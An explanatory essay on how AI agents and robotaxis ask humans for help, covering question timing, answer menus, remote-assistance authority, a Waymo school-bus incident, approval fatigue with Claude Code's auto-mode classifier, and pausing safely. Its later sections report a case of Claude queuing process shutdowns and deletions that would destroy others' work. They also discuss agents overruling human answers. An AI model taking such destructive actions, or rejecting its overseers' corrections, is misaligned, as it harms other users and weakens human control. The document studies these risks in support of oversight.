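The researchers also trained a version without the reward for answerable questions, and it solved only 24.4 per cent of the tasks. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the information the coding agent works from. Their other results make this less certain, because GPT-5 Nano's questions were answerable just as rarely (34 per cent of the time) and it still solved 29.6 per cent of the tasks.

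The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, made 84 incomplete versions of agent tasks and did not let the agents ask anything. Instead, the researchers inserted the missing detail at a fixed point in the work. In one set of tasks, which involved using outside software tools, they measured the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed:

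| When the agent learned the missing detail | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An early answer about the goal nearly doubled the success rate, but most of that benefit was gone 30 per cent of the way through the task, because the agent had already built on a wrong assumption. Answers about inputs helped less at first, but their benefit faded more gradually. Some of the groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The pattern also varied between kinds of work. In a set of software repair tasks, learning about a missing constraint 90 per cent of the way through still raised the success rate from 56 to 68 per cent.

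The researchers also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43 per cent of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50 per cent of the way through, when an answer about the goal would have helped little.

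A correct answer can also fail to help because the agent doesn't use it properly. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), every model that could question a user still solved significantly fewer software tasks than when it had the full instructions from the start. Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, found that asking questions can even make results worse. Each of their 189 tasks was to turn a description of a program into a formal specification in Lean, a language whose statements a computer can check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could ask either up to three or up to ten questions of a simulated developer who had access to the correct specification. It then wrote a fuller description, which a model translated into Lean.

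With GPT-5.6 as the translator, the best result with questions was 65.6 per cent of tasks correct, against 59.3 per cent without, a gain of 12 tasks. When Sonnet 4.6 did the translation itself, it got fewer tasks right with questions than without, under both question limits. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score of any translator without questions, but its score fell when Sonnet 4.6 could ask up to ten. Most of the damage was in the part of the specification that states what the program's output must satisfy. The risk is much smaller when a responder tells a car which lane is closed, because the car doesn't have to rewrite a long document to include the answer.

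### How well models choose their questions

Models are fairly poor at working out what to ask, at least without special training. In the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, a question counts as relevant only if it targets one of the gaps the researchers put into the task. The 300 tasks contain 1,131 gaps, of which 42 per cent are missing details, 36 per cent ambiguities and 22 per cent contradictions. For instance, one database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick".

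On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each resolved about 60 per cent of the gaps, but 54 per cent of Claude's questions were relevant, compared with 36 per cent of Gemini's. Most of the questions a person answered for Gemini would not help. On the software tasks, Claude resolved 35 per cent of the gaps, and 26 per cent of its questions were relevant. The researchers think that models have so much knowledge of normal software practice that they fill gaps with a standard choice, whereas an undefined term in a database is easier to recognise as a gap. Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark's leaderboard, reports that all the models score higher on the database tasks.

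Trinh and colleagues also tested agents that had to ask their questions without looking at the database first. Under this restriction, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11 per cent of the gaps, down from 61 per cent. When an agent has to explore to find a question, it often has to explain what it found before anyone else can answer. For example, to choose between seven similarly named rating columns, a responder would need to know what the columns contain and what the user plans to do with the result.

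Part of the difficulty is writing the question. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) explain in *When and What to Ask* that an earlier test, QuestBench, has a model pick the question it needs from a list. In their own test, AskBench, the model has to write its own questions, and a simulated user reveals only what it asks for. One example asks for a diagnosis of a patient with chest pain but leaves out the patient's age, medical history and heart-trace findings. A model that asks only about age won't learn the rest. AskBench is closer to a working agent's situation, since the agent has no list of good questions to choose from.

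Training can greatly improve a model's judgement about when to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on questions about financial tables, including ambiguous questions that, for instance, did not specify a year. When told only that it could ask, the model asked for clarification on 33 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 41 per cent of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random. After training, it asked on 87 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 26 per cent of the clear ones. The untrained model's answers matched the correct ones less closely when it had to ask every time (0.18 out of 1) than when it could never ask (0.31).

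Trinh and colleagues got a similar improvement by rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalising it for irrelevant ones. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the models learned something general about noticing missing information. However, except for the details that Gulati and colleagues inserted, the answers in these experiments came from language models that had been given the missing information. A real responder may not know the answer, which is the main difficulty with asking a stranger.

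### A refund agent and a police officer's gesture

An AI agent's questions are not always harder to answer than a robotaxi's. For example, a shop's customer-service agent handling a late parcel might send an employee the order, the delivery date and the shop's refund policy, along with four possible answers: refund everything, refund the postage, refuse a refund, or pass the case to a manager.

Any trained employee could answer this in under a minute. The shop has written its preferences into the policy and authorized its staff to make refunds, so the employee only has to apply the policy to facts on the screen. Software can also check that the refund doesn't exceed the payment. Wang and colleagues mention a related system at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that the company can adjust when staff are short. Agent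 work of this kind matches the robotaxi arrangement well, but only because the company prepared for it.

A driving question can be much more open. Waymo says its cars can follow a crossing guard's directions without help. But if a police officer points at a car, then at the pavement, and makes a circling motion, the responder can see the gesture and still not know whether to turn the car around, mount the pavement or let someone past, because only the officer knows what it means. Driving on the pavement would also normally be illegal, though the officer may be able to permit it. The obvious solution is to speak to the officer, which the responder can't do just by choosing a lane on a screen.

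Waymo sends contact with the police to its US-based team for complex cases, not to ordinary responders. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer in Austin who needed to move a Waymo car at the scene of a shooting. The officer got into the car after about 30 seconds, then took nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. Even a company that gets mostly simple questions therefore needs some people who can handle a conversation.

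### Offering a menu of options

If a refund question can be made simple, perhaps other agent questions can too. Agents usually do this by offering a short list of answers, as Claude Code does. The agent finds the possible answers, and the responder only has to compare them.

Majstorović and Diermeyer's system is a detailed example of such a menu for driving. When a car is stuck, the system temporarily lets it consider places where it would not normally drive. It then gives each stretch of a possible route a cost:

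> cost = w₁ × distance + w₂ / preference

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between a short route and an acceptable one. A bus lane has a higher preference score than a pavement, so the system chooses the pavement only if the bus lane is blocked or much longer. It finds up to three good routes, because a longer list could overwhelm the operator, and plans a path along each that the car can physically follow. The operator sees the paths in a 3D view, which highlights the top-ranked one and shows which rule each would relax. The car checks the operator's choice before following it. The researchers developed and tested the basic system in simulation, so their results are not evidence of how well menus work in a commercial fleet.

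An agent could do something similar with the time-zone question by offering head-office time, each shop's local time or a single international standard, and showing yesterday's sales total under each. Even a user who hasn't thought about the problem before could recognise the right total immediately. Holter and colleagues observe that people often need to see examples before they know what they want, which is a strong reason to offer options even when the responder is the principal.

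The main objection is that the list may leave out the real problem. An agent writes the options from its own understanding of the task, so they can all share the same mistake. Gulati and colleagues describe an agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before realising that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. If that agent had asked whether to include one quarter, two or all four, the user could have answered without discovering the misunderstanding. In the refund example, a customer who complains about a late parcel may also mention that they never ordered it. All four options treat the case as a late delivery, but someone may have broken into the customer's account.

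Menus can also influence the answer. Holter and colleagues warn that too much guidance can steer people towards the qualities a system suggests and away from ones they would have thought of themselves. None of the experiments described here compared a menu with an open question on the same tasks, so it is unclear how often menus save time and how often they hide a problem.

Letting the responder type a different answer helps only if they can tell that the listed ones are wrong. Majstorović and Diermeyer's system displays "Zero candidates found" when it has no path to offer, but it gives no such warning when it offers three bad ones. A responder helping a car can usually spot bad paths because they see camera video of the road as well as the car's interpretation of it. Someone answering an agent may see only the agent's summary, which can contain the same mistake as its options. The agent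 could show the user's original request and the relevant files next to the menu, but reading them would use up much of the time the menu was supposed to save.

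## Who has the last word, and what happens when the answer is wrong

After a responder answers, the car or agent has to decide whether to act on the answer. All seven companies that replied to Senator Markey said their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Two weeks after Waymo's reply, federal investigators published an account of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a responder gave it a wrong answer.

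### From advice to remote driving

Aurora gives its responders the least power. It has built its trucks so that nobody, including an intruder who breaks into the system, can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely. Interiano writes that a truck acts on a suggestion only if and when it can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox describe much the same arrangement. A Motional responder can even suggest two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area, but the car decides whether to make them.

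Waymo's responders also give advice, which can still have large effects. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a responder in Michigan called emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

Waymo has one tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the outermost lane of a fast road, a specially trained member of the US team can prompt it to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. McNamara wrote in a February 2026 letter that Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

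Tesla gives its remote responders the most control. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, restart its systems and, if everything else fails, drive it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says in its letter that this gets a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to come and move it. The automated driving system has to grant access first, so the car decides whether a person may drive it, and the person then controls it within those limits. Tesla does not say whether the car would still brake by itself for a pedestrian.

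### How a car checks advice

The companies have not published the software that does the checking, but their letters outline how it works. The car compares the suggested path with what its sensors detect. If a Motional car finds an object in the path, it does not proceed, whatever the responder suggested. It checks at the moment of moving, because the street may have changed since the responder looked at it. For similar reasons, May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, and Zoox says its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with what is there. McNamara writes that Waymo confirms in every software release cycle that its system behaves as designed.

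The check suits paths because cameras, radar and lidar are good at detecting whether a path is clear or blocked. But responders also supply information, such as which lane some cones close, and the car cannot verify that by looking for obstacles. It may have no other way to verify it, since it asked for help because its sensors had not settled the question.

### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's investigation HWY26FH007 concerns an answer of this kind. The facts here come from its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet give a probable cause.

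At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

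The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. A responder in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, suggests that the responder may have lacked a US driving licence or seen an outdated picture. Neither seems likely. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff in the Philippines, and this responder was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would not matter much, because the car had already stopped for the bus and several other cars had passed before the answer came. The responder may simply have misread the video. The wording of the question could also have contributed to the error,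 because it combines two questions (whether the vehicle is a school bus, and whether its signals are on) and doesn't mention that the car will drive on if the answer is "No". The NTSB has not said which explanation is right.

This case is separate from an earlier software fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, traces that fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this fault. It finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the responder's wrong answer, so the recall was not a response to that answer.

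Little is known about what Waymo changed afterwards. The NTSB's account mentions no change to the question, the software or the training. Waymo's general policy is to decertify a responder immediately for a mistake and retrain them before they return to live work, but it has not said whether it did so here. Markey had asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo replied five weeks after the incident and treated that information as confidential. In a November 2026 statement about its cars rather than its responders, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" to how the cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

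The wider problem continued after January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is investigating another Austin case, from 25 March. In November NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) does not say how many of those incidents involved a responder. The NTSB's final report may show how many of the Austin cases did, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects it to take 12 to 24 months.

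### Why the car did not reject the answer

Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' promise that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo has stressed that there were no collisions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that when the NTSB began its investigation, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, so his comparison has some basis.

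Even so, a car can avoid every collision and still break this law, which exists because a collision check can't rule out every danger. No sensor on an oncoming car can detect a child hidden behind a bus, so a road that is clear when the car starts to move can have a child in it two seconds later. In another of the Austin incidents, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

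The wrong answer probably also disabled the check that should have caught it. A car programmed to follow the rules will not pass a school bus with active signals. But if its software accepts an answer that the signals are off, the rule no longer applies, and the software treats the path as clear and passing as legal.

The alternative is for the car to treat an answer as evidence and combine it with its own. The threshold formula with a fallible responder assumes that the answer simply replaces the car's judgement. Suppose instead that the car puts the chance that the signals are active at p, and that the responder gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is correct. After the responder says "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

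> p × e / (p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e))

If p is 90 per cent and e is 5 per cent, the result is 0.045/0.14, so there is still about a 32 per cent chance that the signals are active after a responder who is right 95 per cent of the time answers "No". The inputs are invented, since Waymo has not published the car's estimate or its responders' error rate. With these inputs, the car should stay where it is unless waiting is at least a third as bad as passing the bus illegally.

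The car could also ask a second responder. If that person also said "No", the chance would fall to about 2 per cent, provided the two responders' mistakes were independent. They might not be, because both people would be looking at the same video. A simpler safeguard would be a rule that a responder can make the car more cautious around a school bus but can't clear it to proceed while its sensors still suggest a stop arm. But the car might then wait a long time for a parked bus with a faulty arm, which is the sort of situation remote assistance exists to resolve.

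### Choosing and training responders

If a car can't always catch a wrong answer, much depends on the people who answer. The table lists the requirements for these people at the five companies whose letters give the most detail.

| Company | Driving licence | Training | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US, with five years of driving history | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice | 12 hours |
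| May Mobility | US | Simulations, then private roads, then supervised work on public roads | 7¾ hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | US, except for a few staff with physical disabilities | About 60 days, including a closed course | Not stated |
| Tesla | US, held for at least three years | Classroom, time behind the wheel, simulated cases | 7½ hours of active work |
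| Waymo | US or Philippine | A test for each type of request, and recertification every six months | 9 hours |

Waymo also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, and requires its overseas staff to speak upper-intermediate English. Markey's office objects to the Philippine licences because the rules of the road differ between countries. Waymo says it trains responders with those licences on local American rules. The objection would apply most strongly to questions about the law, but the one wrong answer the NTSB has described in detail came from an American centre.

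The companies also look for mistakes afterwards. May Mobility searches its records for sessions that a responder could have handled better, turns them into simulations, and reviews them with that responder. Tesla audits a random sample of requests and takes a responder off duty for coaching if it finds a gap in their knowledge. Few AI agents have responders who are selected, trained or audited like this.

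None of the seven letters gives the share of answers that are wrong. Motional says its remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss, but a responder can give many wrong answers without causing either. The letters are therefore good evidence of what the companies do to prevent errors, but very little evidence of how well those measures work.

### Answering, approving and taking over

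People can exercise three kinds of authority over a machine, and each tends to go wrong in a different way. When a person answers the machine's question, the main risk is that the answer is wrong. A person who approves an action may do so without checking it properly. A person who takes over may not know what state the machine left the work in.

Taking over from a coding agent means stopping it and editing the code by hand. Tesla limits takeovers to walking or jogging speed, but a programmer has no such limit and usually has time to read before making changes.

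The three can also overlap. The Austin responder answered what looked like a factual question, but the answer worked as an approval because it released the car. Similarly, if an agent asks "Is this folder still in use?" and deletes the folder when the user says no, the user has approved a deletion without seeing the word "delete". Naming the action in the question would be safer.

### How carefully people approve commands

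The best evidence on approvals comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier (a separate automated check) reviews each action the agent proposes and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that the classifier worked well.

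Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it.

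The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, and the other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

In this test, requiring a person to approve every command the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more, raising the total from 937 to 943 of the 1,053.

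The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is usually called approval fatigue. People who have approved a long run of harmless requests stop reading them. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length.

The gap is so wide that the result probably holds for routine commands, despite two objections. Real users may do somewhat better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones.

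Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who don't.

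Users approve plans less readily than commands, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. Plans come up less often than commands, and they concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than any classifier. This suggests asking people to judge only a few decisions that they are well placed to make. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

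It is unclear whether robotaxi responders suffer from the same fatigue. They have training, scheduled breaks and supervisors, none of which the testers are reported to have had. But responders also answer long runs of similar requests, and no company has published how their accuracy changes during a shift. A robotaxi company could measure the change much as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a recorded scene with a known answer.

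### When an agent should question the answer

An agent usually has no equivalent of a car's sensors for checking what its principal wants. How well it can check an answer depends on whether the answer supplies a fact, a preference or authority.

Facts are the easiest to check. Suppose an agent asks whether a database holds only test data, and the user says yes, but the agent then finds last night's customer orders in it. It should show the user the orders and ask again before deleting anything. When the answer is a preference, the agent can only compare it with what the user has said before. If the user said in the morning that the program must work offline and later picks a design that needs an internet connection, the agent should point out the conflict. If there is no conflict, it should follow the user's choice even if it would have chosen differently. When the question is one of authority,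 the agent can check whether the person is entitled to decide. An employee who may refund up to £500 can't approve a refund of £900, however sure they are that the customer deserves it.

An agent that questions an answer has to make another help request. If it asked for confirmation of everything, its user would soon learn to confirm without reading, as the approval results suggest. A reasonable policy is to question an answer only when the agent has specific evidence against it, not just general doubt about the user's judgement, and the next step would be hard to undo.

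Rejecting an answer is more worrying, because it could weaken human control. People can correct an agent's mistakes only if it accepts their corrections, and an agent that rejects every answer it thinks is wrong will also reject some that are right. It may judge answers poorly, given how overconfident the agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study were. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed other people's unfinished work. An agent that can make that mistake should not be allowed to overrule the person who tries to stop it.

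Designers can address this worry by letting an agent hold back after a person says yes, but never go ahead after a person says no. If the Waymo car in Austin had stayed put despite the responder's answer, Waymo's staff could still have looked again or sent someone. The rule needs an exception for instructions to stop, which the agent must always obey. If a user tells it to cancel a running job and it declines to act, the job keeps running.

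Auto mode follows part of this approach. The separate classifier, rather than the agent, decides which actions to block. It never approves certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside server, even if the user asks for them. The user can still run the command by hand or switch to another mode, so they keep the last word but have to take a deliberate step to use it. An employer can add more prohibitions or turn auto mode off for its staff, which shifts some control from the user to the employer.

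This arrangement works only if users leave it on, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

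## Stopping safely while waiting for an answer

A car or an agent that asks for help has to do something until the answer arrives. The robotaxi companies' general rule is that the car must stay safe even if nobody replies, which usually means stopping. Agents need a similar rule, though a stopped car or agent can also cause harm.

### The parts of the delay

The delay between a question and its answer consists of the time both take to travel over the network, any time the question waits in a queue for a free responder, and the time the responder takes to read it, think and reply.

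The companies have disclosed most about the network part, usually called latency. Waymo's one-way medians of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad cover only this part. McNamara writes that the US centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart, because the network route matters more than physical distance. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey obtained figures from other companies. Nuro's one-way latency is 200 milliseconds, and May Mobility's is 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500. At Motional, information takes 300 milliseconds to get from the car to the responder but only 80 in the other direction, perhaps because video contains far more data than a reply. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

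Much less is known about how long a request waits in the queue and how long the responder then takes to answer it. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" covers the whole exchange and doesn't separate the two. Motional measures how long its staff take to connect to a request and to resolve it, but didn't include the results in its letter.

Suppose Waymo's average wait for an answer is ten seconds. The round trip over the network would take about 0.3 seconds for a responder in Michigan and 0.5 for one in the Philippines, so using the overseas responder would make the wait only 2 per cent longer. On these figures, a short queue or a hesitant responder would add far more delay than the overseas latency, which Markey's office treats as a serious risk. The network figures are medians, however, so they don't show the longest delays.

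For an AI agent, network time is negligible. Most of the delay is the time before the user notices the question, which may be longer if they are supervising several agents.

### Why latency matters more for remote driving

A remote driver steers by watching video and making constant small corrections. Latency delays both the video and the corrections, so the driver may keep correcting for a position the car has already left. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels about 4 metres in that time at 30 mph, but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph, the limit Tesla sets for its remote drivers. McNamara says this sensitivity to latency is why Waymo has never used remote driving.

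A responder who gives advice doesn't have this problem, because the car does its own steering and braking. The delay happens once per question rather than with every correction. Markey's office found no research or federal standard establishing how much latency would make advice dangerous.

Advice can still go out of date. If a responder takes eight seconds to answer, the scene may have changed by then, and that delay matters much more than the quarter of a second the answer spends on the network. The car can recheck whether its path is clear, but it can't recheck everything, as the school bus case in Austin showed.

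### The minimal risk condition

Interiano says Aurora has a safety requirement that a truck's safety should not suffer if a responder doesn't reply, for whatever reason. In that case, the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

This manoeuvre takes the truck to its minimal risk condition. The other companies have similar plans for a lost connection. Zoox's cars can pull over without a connection, Nuro's come to a safe state, and Waymo's look for a safe place to pull over if they can't keep a stable link. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they ask for help, so they have less to do if the connection fails. Similarly, a Waymo car that detects a collision alerts a responder but pulls over whether or not the responder confirms it.

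Markey's office objects that these plans assume a car can reach a safe stopping place without help. This concern is reasonable because the cones or crowd that made the car ask for help may also be blocking the kerb.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the minimal risk condition also assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary car, and sometimes they can't. The condition comes from a view of safety that is mostly about avoiding collisions, and a car that slows down or stops is less likely to hit anything.

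### When a stopped car is the hazard

The best-documented example comes from the mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, where a police officer had to drive a Waymo car away. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, the car was stopped in the middle of Nueces Street, blocking an ambulance. Axios reported that the car had been attempting a U-turn and had stopped sideways across the road. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ambulance had to take another route.

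A second blockage that night received less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, and four or five Waymo cars were lined up at an intersection with ambulances behind them. The Austin Chronicle reports that police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistance. City officials said that the first blockage did not affect patient care, but the Chronicle reports no similar assurance about the second.

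None of these cars had hit anyone, so they were behaving safely in the sense of avoiding collisions. Neither Axios nor the Chronicle reports whether the cars had asked for help before the crews got in touch. Either way, the crews had to make contact themselves when they had other work to do.

The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a Waymo car blocked crews for more than three minutes at a fatal gas explosion, partly because the remote worker asked for an officer's identification. The source is an AI-generated summary and therefore weak evidence. Checking who is calling stops strangers from moving cars, but it lengthens the wait in an emergency.

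Tandon and colleagues also report that robotaxis in San Francisco repeatedly made unplanned stops in traffic lanes, blocking buses and light rail, and that several in Austin pulled over as a precaution during severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. A stopped car can also run out of power, and then no answer from a remote assistant will get it moving. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic on 4 July 2026.

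These cases come from news reports, hearings and official complaints, which tend to record the stops that went badly. Nobody has published a count of the stops that caused no trouble, so the share that are hazardous is unknown. The US regulator, NHTSA, still considers the problem common enough to act on. In a letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme" cases.

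Cars are also more likely to need help in confusing places, such as roadworks and emergency scenes, where a stopped car is most likely to be in the way. Stopping is therefore probably less safe where cars ask for help than on an average stretch of road.

### What an agent can do while it waits

An agent's equivalent of parking at the roadside is to leave its work in a state that can last indefinitely without harming anyone or making the work harder to finish. The agent then has four options, which it can combine.

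The simplest option for an agent waiting for an answer is to pause, as Claude Code does when it asks a clarification question. Pausing is safe if nothing outside the task depends on the unfinished work. It is less safe if other people or programs are using something the agent has only partly changed, or if time is running out.

The agent can also continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but only if it can tell which parts of the job the answer will affect. For example, an agent that has asked whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount can still build the page where they enter an address. It can also keep looking for the answer itself, as Waymo's cars do while they wait, but that will rarely settle a question about what the user prefers.

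A third option is to take only reversible steps. The agent can read files, run tests, edit a private copy or save an email as a draft. However, whether a step is reversible depends on what happens next. An agent can correct a wrong price on a web page in seconds, but it can't undo the effect on customers who have already read it. A long series of small edits can also be tedious to undo, even if each one is easy to reverse.

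Finally, the agent can proceed on a stated assumption. It tells the user, for example, that it is using each shop's local time for the sales report, and carries on unless the user objects. Let p be the chance that the assumption is right, T the length of the wait, w the loss from each hour of delay, and r the cost of undoing the work if the assumption is wrong. If the agent could use the whole wait productively, proceeding is better than pausing when:

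> p × w × T > (1 − p) × r

If an agent is 80 per cent likely to be right and its user will be away for 12 hours, proceeding is worthwhile as long as undoing a mistake would delay the work by less than 48 hours. If the agent is overconfident and is really only 50 per cent likely to be right, the limit falls to 12 hours. For an agent that is 80 per cent likely to be right and has a responder who answers in ten seconds, the limit is 40 seconds. A machine therefore has little reason to guess when its responders are fast, but may have good reason to when its user has gone to bed.

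An agent that gets no answer can act on an assumption about a fact or a preference, but not on an assumption that it has authority. If it asks permission to delete some files and nobody replies, it still doesn't have permission.

### A harmless pause and a harmful one

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a chart to a draft report that is due on Friday. On Tuesday evening the agent asks whether the chart should show revenue or profit, and the user answers the next morning. The draft is saved and nobody else is using it, so the pause only delays the work by a night. The agent could have drawn both charts while it waited, but doing nothing would have caused little harm.

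Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's customer records from an old database to a new one. It has copied 60,000 of the 100,000 records and switched the website to the new database, but the warehouse still reads its orders from the old one. The agent then finds some customers with two different addresses and asks which address to keep.

The agent's question is sensible, but pausing at that point would be like a robotaxi stopping in the middle of the road, because the website will keep taking orders that warehouse staff can't see. At 200 orders an hour, an eight-hour wait would leave 1,600 orders unpacked. Each new order would also make the two databases more different and harder to reconcile.

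The agent still has better choices. It can set aside the customers with two addresses, finish copying the rest and connect the warehouse to the new database, provided those customers have no orders waiting. Or it can switch the website back to the old database, copy the new orders across and then wait. It would have been better still to search all the records for conflicts before changing anything, and to switch the website last.

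Databases have a partial safeguard called a transaction, which groups several changes so that none of them take effect if the agent fails halfway through. But an open transaction can lock the records it touches, so an agent that waits overnight with one open may prevent other programs from changing those records, much as a stopped robotaxi blocks traffic.

A deadline can also make pausing harmful. Suppose an agent finds a cheap train fare that expires at 6 p.m. and asks at 5 whether the user wants to return on Thursday or Friday, but the user is in a meeting until 7. If the user has authorised the purchase, the agent could buy a ticket that allows free changes. If not, it should let the fare expire, because losing a discount is better than spending someone's money without permission. The agent should include the deadline in its question. The user could also avoid the problem by saying at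 the start what the agent should do if they don't reply.

Aurora's requirement applies fairly directly to agents. Before an agent asks a question, it should consider what would happen if no answer ever came. If the result would be unacceptable, the agent should first finish the current step or undo it. An agent can often avoid such a result more easily than a car can, because it can choose the order of its work and ask before it begins the risky part.

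### Asking before commitments build up

Even when waiting is safe, a late answer may be worth less than an early one. Gulati and colleagues explain this with a simple model of commitment. Let V(0) be the benefit of learning a missing detail at the start of a task, and C(t) the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on that detail. The benefit of learning it at time t is then at most:

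> V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

In the researchers' tasks with outside software tools, knowing the goal from the start raised the success rate by 40 percentage points. If half of the agent's actions depended on its guess about the goal, a later answer could add at most 20 points. The measured benefit halfway through the task was only 4 points. This fits the model, which gives only an upper limit, and an agent may also struggle to fit new information into work it has already done. The researchers did not measure C(t) directly, so the results don't confirm the model.

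One task was to export data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without more detail, the models chose JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. When they learned early that the user wanted CSV, a simple table format, they used it from the start. When they learned it halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90 per cent of the way through, all three had finished the job in the wrong format.

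The loss was smaller in software repair. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent learned the missing detail | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 81% | 79% |
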